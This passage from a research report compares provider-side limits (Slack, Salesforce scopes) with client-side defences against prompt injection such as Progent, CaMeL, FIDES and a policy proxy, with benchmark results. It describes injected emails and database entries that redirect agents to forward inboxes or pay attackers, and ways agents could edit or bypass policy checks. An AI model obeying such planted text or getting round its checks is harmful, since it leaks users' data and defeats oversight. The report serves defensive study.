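An application can copy 100,000 messages in two minutes at 50 requests a minute, but needs more than four and a half days under the new limits. Slack (2025) first planned to apply these limits to existing installations too, in September 2025 and later in March 2026, but its current notice exempts those installations.

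At the same time, Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) made the Marketplace the only permitted channel for selling applications and restricted how applications may store and share data. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reads the terms as banning bulk export, lasting copies and any use of the data in large language models. The claim about language models seems too broad, because Slack's documentation invites developers to give a model search results as context, though it bans using them for training.

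Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes the replacement for bulk copying. When a user asks something, the application sends a search and receives matching messages, which it must not store. Searching private conversations requires approval from both an administrator and the user. Applications sold outside the Marketplace cannot use the API. Slack relies on the developer's contractual promise not to store messages, since it cannot see what the developer's server does with them after delivery. In October 2025, Slack added terms on temporary caching and legally required storage (Slack, 2025).

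The change affected AI products immediately. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) says that Glean, which sells search across a business's applications, told customers they could no longer add Slack data to its index. Glean could query Slack only one search at a time, so its answers depended on the quality of Slack's own search. The effect on security is unknown because Slack did not report how much abuse there was before the change. Applications already installed can still read in bulk.

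### What the platforms' measures can and cannot stop

Reviewing applications before they get access works best against deception. A reviewer would have noticed a stranger's application named "Google Docs", and an administrator who has to install a fake Data Loader has more time to become suspicious than an employee on the phone. Slack says it checks an application's security and compares the scopes it requests with what it does. But approval for Salesforce's own marketplace did not stop thieves from taking Drift's tokens.

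A platform that removes a scope for everyone doesn't have to judge individual developers. After April 2015, a developer's mistake or a deceptive quiz app could no longer expose data about a user's friends, unless Facebook had exempted the developer. Removing a scope ends useful applications as well as harmful ones, so platforms give notice. Facebook gave a year's notice, which was too long for a permission that was already leaking data. A provider could instead stop new grants immediately and give existing applications time to adapt, as Google partly did with Gmail.

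Central revocation is fast and doesn't require users to revoke access themselves. Salesforce could cancel Drift's tokens for hundreds of companies in one step because its authorization server recorded which application held them. But the attackers had finished exporting data two days earlier, so revocation could only limit further use. It also disconnected customers whose data no one had touched. A provider that issues short-lived tokens and watches for unusual exports would depend less on others to report a theft.

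Review costs small developers more relative to their income. A $15,000 assessment comes to 1.5 cents per user for a product with a million users and $150 per user for one with a hundred. Even free review takes work. Slack charges nothing for a Marketplace listing, but Dust, a startup that builds AI assistants, had to adapt its Slack bot and data connection and negotiate a listing. The Marketplace rules also prohibited the bulk indexing that some of Dust's features used. The Salesforce change required less of developers but moved work to their customers. In *Connected App Restriction Salesforce & LinkPoint ConnectMe*, LinkPoint360 told administrators to install its product before the deadline, though users had previously connected without installing it.

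### Whether the limits also exclude competitors

A platform that decides which applications are safe may also sell products that compete with them. Facebook's internal emails, which a British parliamentary committee published in 2018, show that in January 2013 Mark Zuckerberg approved cutting off access to friends' data for Vine, Twitter's video application. That was more than a year before Facebook withdrew the same data from all applications on privacy grounds. A US federal judge held in 2021 that a general policy of refusing access to competitors did not itself break antitrust law, so a restriction may be intended to limit competition and still be lawful.

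Slack's September 2022 terms barred developers from using its API "to replicate or compete with the Services" (Slack, 2022). When new terms replaced them in 2025, McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Slack was blocking other software companies' access even if their customers permitted it.

Zulip's *Who owns your Slack history* (2025) argues that Slack could have warned users about unreviewed applications and required workspace owners to approve them. Zulip sells a competing chat service, but the suggestion is reasonable, and Salesforce adopted a similar approach for connected apps a few months later. Administrator approval would not have removed every risk Slack described, because attackers could still steal the messages an approved company had copied into its index. But it would have let customers decide whether a better search tool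 was worth that risk.

Slack now has a larger product of its own to protect. In March 2026, it turned Slackbot into an assistant that can search a company's data and act on it, according to Fortune's *Salesforce reinvents Slack for the AI age* (2026). In June, Anthropic and Slack launched Claude Tag, which places Claude in a channel, where it reads the history and builds a memory. Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026) argues that the data is as exposed as before, only to a different reader. This argument overlooks the difference between a partner Slack has vetted and an unknown developer. Slack's terms also prohibit training and bulk export, which answering questions in a channel does not involve. But Claude's lasting memory does resemble the stored copies that Glean had to give up.

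Salesforce has meanwhile opened other parts of its platform to outside agents. The Indian Express' *What is Headless 360* describes more than 60 MCP tools, released in April 2026, that let customers connect agents from Microsoft, Google or Anthropic. In August, Salesforce (2026) announced a closer partnership with Anthropic but said its business data would be available to any agent. This counts against the claim that Salesforce simply wants to keep competitors out.

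Instead of cutting back third-party access, a platform may want to charge the third parties or their customers. According to The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps*, Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, as a step toward fees. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reports that more autonomous agents will use up paid credits when they call Salesforce's MCP server. Registration would make it easier for Salesforce to revoke a compromised agent's access and to bill for an agent's work.

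The objection is therefore much stronger for some restrictions than for others. Salesforce's rule on connected apps lets the customer's administrator choose the software, so it gives Salesforce little power to exclude a competitor. Slack's limits override the customer's choice and affect companies whose products resemble its own. They also address a real security risk, even if Slack's motives are mixed. Customers could judge the limits better if Slack applied the same published storage rules to its own assistant and its partners. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raises a similar question, because Amazon is developing its own agents.

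### Why an agent is harder to review

A reviewer can check the permissions a mail-merge application requests against its description. The application needs to read contacts and send messages, so a request to delete mail would stand out. The invoice assistant has no fixed set of tasks. Its user may ask it to pay a bill today and delete old newsletters tomorrow, and both requests fit the description "helps with email". Some task could justify almost any scope, so the reviewer has little reason to refuse one.

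A reviewer can still examine who publishes the agent, how the publisher stores tokens, how long it keeps data and whether the agent asks before it sends or deletes anything. Those checks address the failures at Drift and Context.ai, but they do not establish how the agent will behave after the review. A fixed-purpose application usually departs from its declared use because its developer changes it or someone steals its tokens, whereas prompt injection can redirect an approved agent even when its publisher's code and security have not changed since the review.

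Revocation also handles that failure poorly. If one email makes the assistant forward a private message, cancelling the assistant's identifier would disconnect every user, most of whom never received the email. The provider could revoke only the affected user's token, but the next user to receive such an email would be just as vulnerable.

Slack's search interface relies less on a declared purpose because it attaches conditions to each search. When someone calls an application from a public channel, Slack returns results only from public channels, even if the user has granted access to private ones. A prompt injection in that channel therefore cannot make the search return private messages for a public reply. When an agent works outside Slack, no channel limits the search, so it covers everything the user has allowed.

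Reviewing every client in advance would also remove much of the convenience of the Model Context Protocol, which lets unfamiliar clients connect. A provider could instead require review only for clients that read data in bulk or delete it. Google and Slack already divide applications roughly this way.

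## Provider-side enforcement compared with client-side rules

The agent's own software has the user's instruction and the text that led to a request, so it can apply rules that a single tool provider cannot.

Zhou and Zhang sort research on agent access control into four families: writing policies, establishing identity and delegation, checking actions, and controlling information flow. They place the authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) under identity and delegation and call its scopes coarse-grained. The main client-side designs check actions or control information flow.

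### Permission prompts

An agent application can show the user each tool call and wait for approval before sending it. This check runs inside the application, so it can cover commands on the user's computer as well as payments. For a payment, the user has to judge whether the payee is right.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue that approving every tool call takes too much effort and removes the benefit of having an agent. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn that approval prompts can cause confirmation fatigue and that attackers can trick the person answering them. Prompts therefore work better if another mechanism selects the few calls that need one.

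### Progent's rules on tool calls

Progent is a program that checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed.

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack. The model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack, and someone has to approve them because they permit new calls.
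3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, `alice`. The model limits the Slack rule to that recipient, and Progent applies the change automatically.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent continues with the summary.

Two of the resulting rules, in simplified notation, are:

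```text
allow read_emails      when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg   when to = "alice"
```

An SMT solver, a program that tests logical formulas, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy permits any call that the current one does not, the change needs approval. Only 6% of policy updates in the tests needed it. A language model that an attacker has fooled can still propose a bad rule, but it cannot widen the policy without approval.

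The false invoice could get around this. If the first policy allowed payments to any account, a later rule limiting them to the attacker's account would permit fewer calls, so Progent would apply it without requiring approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs.

### CaMeL and FIDES track where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no data from tools, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but cannot call tools. For the invoice, the program might be:

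```python
email  = get_invoice_email()
payee  = quarantined_llm("Which account does this name?", email)
amount = quarantined_llm("What amount is due?", email)
send_payment(payee, amount)
```

Text in the email cannot add a call to this program, but it can still supply the attacker's account as `payee`. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. A policy might require the user to confirm any payee taken from an email.

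FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels data by who may read it and whether it is trustworthy. Once the planning model has read a stranger's email, everything it does next counts as untrusted, so the policy can refuse a payment. To avoid this, FIDES can hide the email in a variable and have a quarantined model extract an answer in a fixed format. The planner can choose its next step after seeing earlier results, whereas a CaMeL program is fixed in advance.

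Costa and colleagues assume that data is already labeled or that software can infer the labels, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. They acknowledge that the sender may have shared the email more widely.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as its user's instruction and sent the email. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

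### Results on AgentDojo

The benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024) simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel booking, and plants attacks in the data that tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided its tools among several agents to make MultiAgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals.

| Defence | Model running the agent | Successful attacks without it | With it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
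| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% | Shi and colleagues |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 attacks | 0 | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL on each agent | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Multi-CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Multi-CaMeL | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
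| Multi-CaMeL | GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

In the Progent tests, the software automatically approved every wider policy to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies for GPT-4o, no attack succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so they tested how well its fixed programs work but not its rules on data.

The defences differ more in how many harmless tasks they let the agent finish. Shi and colleagues report that Progent left task completion largely unchanged. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 41.0% to 59.0% of tasks, depending on the environment, compared with 70.0% to 98.8% for an agent without policy checks. Many of the banking failures were tasks that required the agent to follow instructions in a file. FIDES would probably refuse to pay a genuine emailed invoice for the same reason. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's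 o1 raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a program before seeing any data.

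AgentDojo's fixed attacks rarely succeed against recent models, so a defence has little room to improve the results. *aiAuthZ* tested its gateway with two 2026 models, each on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, and no attack succeeded even without the gateway. The gateway reduced completion of harmless tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

A model that resists fixed attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of reusing the same text. Fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time, and a filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero. Generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, and 13.2% in banking. The filter also cut completion of harmless tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

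AutoDojo's attacks worked more often when the user left more for the agent to decide. A request like "Pay the invoice in my email", for example, leaves the payee and the amount open. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the task left the action open and 13.9% of those where the user had specified everything.

### A policy check at the tool boundary

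Some of these checks can run outside both the agent and the tool provider's existing service. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a proxy that holds the service's credential and handles every request and reply. They work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a fuller version of the system.

The party responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. A separate policy for each agent can narrow that limit but never widen it. The proxy then handles a call as follows:

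1. It identifies the agent from information the agent cannot change, and selects the policies that apply.
2. It blocks the call, holds it for approval or lets it continue.
3. If the call continues, the proxy may narrow it, for example by limiting a search to one team's records.
4. It removes forbidden records and fields from the reply before the agent sees them.

Scopes normally do not provide this last control. An agent with permission to read a support ticket usually receives the whole ticket, including any password a customer has pasted into it.

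Millstone and colleagues tested the proxy on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two services for tracking work. They ran 3,621 trials of 71 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change succeeded.

| Result | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and proxy |
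|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

Written instructions made the agents' answers more discreet but barely changed what the agents read. When Millstone and colleagues gave each group of related tasks equal weight, the proxy reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9).

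The researchers chose tasks in which policy should usually intervene, and 12 of the 71 included a request for something the proxy was meant to block or hold. The fall in completed tasks therefore does not measure how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work. A fault in the simulated services affected 116 of the main trials, but excluding those trials changed the security result by less than one point.

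The agent could still infer some hidden information. In four trials, it worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, it searched a hidden field repeatedly and learned about its contents from the number of matches.

Such a proxy is provider-side enforcement if the tool provider runs it. An employer can also run one for a service it uses, as long as the agent has no other route to that service.

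### Which control stops which threat

In this table, "stopped" means the control blocks the threat if its policy is right and every relevant call passes through it. "Limited" means the control makes the threat less likely or less harmful. The entries are inferences from how each control works, not test results.

| Threat | Provider-side enforcement | Permission prompts | Call rules (Progent) | Data tracking (CaMeL, FIDES) | Boundary proxy |
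|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | Limited | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Limited |
| Malicious client | Limited | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Limited |
| Excessive scope | Limited | Limited | Stopped | Limited | Stopped |
| Wrong operand | Limited | Limited | Limited | Stopped | Limited |
| Cross-tool leak | Limited | Limited | Limited | Stopped | Limited |
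| Local action | Not addressed | Limited | Limited | Limited | Not addressed |
| Faulty or dishonest agent software | Limited | Not addressed | Limited | Not addressed | Limited |

Someone who steals a token can send requests from another computer, where the prompts, call rules and data tracking in the user's agent don't apply. The provider can limit the harm by checking each token's audience, keeping token lifetimes short, revoking stolen tokens and binding tokens to a key. A proxy that keeps the service's credential away from the agent removes one place to steal it from, but an attacker could still break into the proxy.

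An attacker has no reason to make a malicious client, such as an application with a familiar name, run the user's prompts, rules or tracking. The provider can restrict registration and check redirect addresses, but a user may still approve the wrong application. The proxy applies the owner's limit even to an agent with no policy of its own, but it has no effect if the malicious client obtains a token and calls the service directly.

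When a token has excessive scope, Progent and the proxy can block every call outside a narrower policy. The provider can offer narrower scopes but does not know the user's task. A prompt to the user helps if they notice a call the task does not need. CaMeL and FIDES restrict what untrusted text can make the agent do, but the planning model may still use the extra access by mistake.

The false invoice supplies a wrong operand, the account number. Questions about new payees, grants for a single transaction and permission prompts all depend on the user noticing the error. Progent and the proxy can check the account against a list, but they cannot determine whether an unfamiliar account belongs to the supplier. Data tracking can stop the payment because the account number came from an untrusted email, but the same rule also stops payments to a genuine new supplier.

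In a cross-tool leak, such as a bank balance emailed to a stranger, data tracking can carry the bank's restriction to the mail tool. But the tracking can miss information that passes through a program's decisions. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's interpreter can treat a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined which branch set it. The other controls are less precise. A mail provider, a Progent rule or a proxy can block outside recipients, the proxy can withhold the balance from the agent, and a user can refuse the email.

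Deleting a file on the user's computer involves neither a provider nor the proxy, but the agent application can prompt the user for approval first. Progent can check the command if the developer builds Progent into the agent, but its separate proxy version can't check tools built into the agent. CaMeL and FIDES can check local tools that they run, but they may not account for everything a shell command will do.

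Faulty or dishonest agent software can show the user one payee and send the bank another, so its own confirmation prompts do not protect against this. The same software runs CaMeL or FIDES, so it can skip their checks. Progent's separate proxy can check only the calls that the software sends through it. The provider and the boundary proxy can refuse forbidden calls, but they cannot control what the software does with data they have allowed it to read.

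### What each side can see

The provider can check who delegated authority, and the agent platform can trace where the content behind a call came from. Surapani and colleagues argue that a decision about the call needs both pieces of information.

The provider has information the platform lacks. For example, the bank may know that other customers have reported the attacker's account, or that another application has already used most of the daily limit. The boundary proxy can inspect every request and reply it carries, but not the model's reasoning or its final answer to the user.

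### Who can tamper with the check

Progent runs its check outside the language model, but the check may run on the same computer as the agent, unlike a provider's check. An agent that can run commands there may be able to edit the policy, or find a token and call the provider directly. Moving the check to a separate machine stops the agent from editing the policy but not from calling the provider directly.

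Millstone and colleagues graded several systems on whether the agent can read, change or bypass the policy. They gave full marks to Progent and their own proxy, and partial marks to CaMeL and PAuth, the research design in which each provider checks calls against the user's task. They based the grades on their own reading of public documents, not on attacks against the systems.

People can also weaken a check. A user can choose "Always Allow", a developer can remove Progent, and a provider can change its rules for everyone without asking.

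### Who writes and maintains the policy

A provider defines its scopes once and can update them when its interface changes. These limits are broad because they must suit millions of customers. Client-side rules can fit one user's task, but someone has to write them for every tool and correct them when a provider changes something.

Language models can do part of this work. A model wrote Progent's policies, and the first policy alone reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 2.5%. CaMeL also needs the format of each tool's replies before it writes a program, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of those formats. The boundary proxy needs similar information to find the fields it should remove. According to a survey that Millstone and colleagues cite, only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers declared their output format.

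### Whose interests the policy serves

A provider's limits can protect its business as well as its customers, as the dispute over Slack's limits on bulk reading showed. A client-side rule can protect the user from the provider, for example by stopping an agent from giving the user's home address to a shop that asks for it.

The agent platform competes on how many tasks its agent finishes, so it has a reason to keep permission prompts rare and default rules loose. In a workplace, the employer may set the rules instead. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each add lasting rules, and a lower-priority rule cannot override a higher-priority one. Whoever sets the order of priority therefore decides whose rules prevail. Millstone and colleagues let the data's owner make the final decision, and warn that the proxy's logs could let an employer monitor its staff.

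### Why separate results cannot be subtracted

None of these studies tests provider-side enforcement and client-side rules on the same agents, tasks and attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closest, comparing its own system with Progent on the same model. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and the paper's own system completed 58.8%. Both systems check the agent's calls on the agent's side, so the comparison provides no evidence about OAuth. Millstone and colleagues compared their proxy with written instructions and a model that reviews answers, but not with narrower scopes or Progent.

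The difference between two studies' attack rates reflects differences in their tests as well as the effect of the defence. Even without a defence, results for the same model vary between studies. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.69% of the time in the original AgentDojo tests and 39.9% in Progent's. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks in the original tests, but at least 70% in every environment in the FIDES tests. Different model versions, prompts or attack wording could each explain such gaps.

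The studies also measure different outcomes. AgentDojo counts attacks that achieve their goal, so an attack fails if the model ignores it. AuthBench, which tests PAuth, starts from calls that are already wrong and counts how many the servers block. Millstone and colleagues count a failure as soon as protected data reaches the model, even if nothing else happens. Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests also record which unauthorized actions an agent could still have performed. By that measure, an agent with a broad token remains a risk even if it resisted every attack in the benchmark.

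The block rates of provider-side enforcement and client-side rules cannot be added, because both may catch some of the same attacks. If the first blocked 50% of a set of attacks and the second blocked 40%, together they could block anywhere from 50% to 90%. A useful experiment would run the same attacks with neither control, with each alone and with both, and record which control refused each call.
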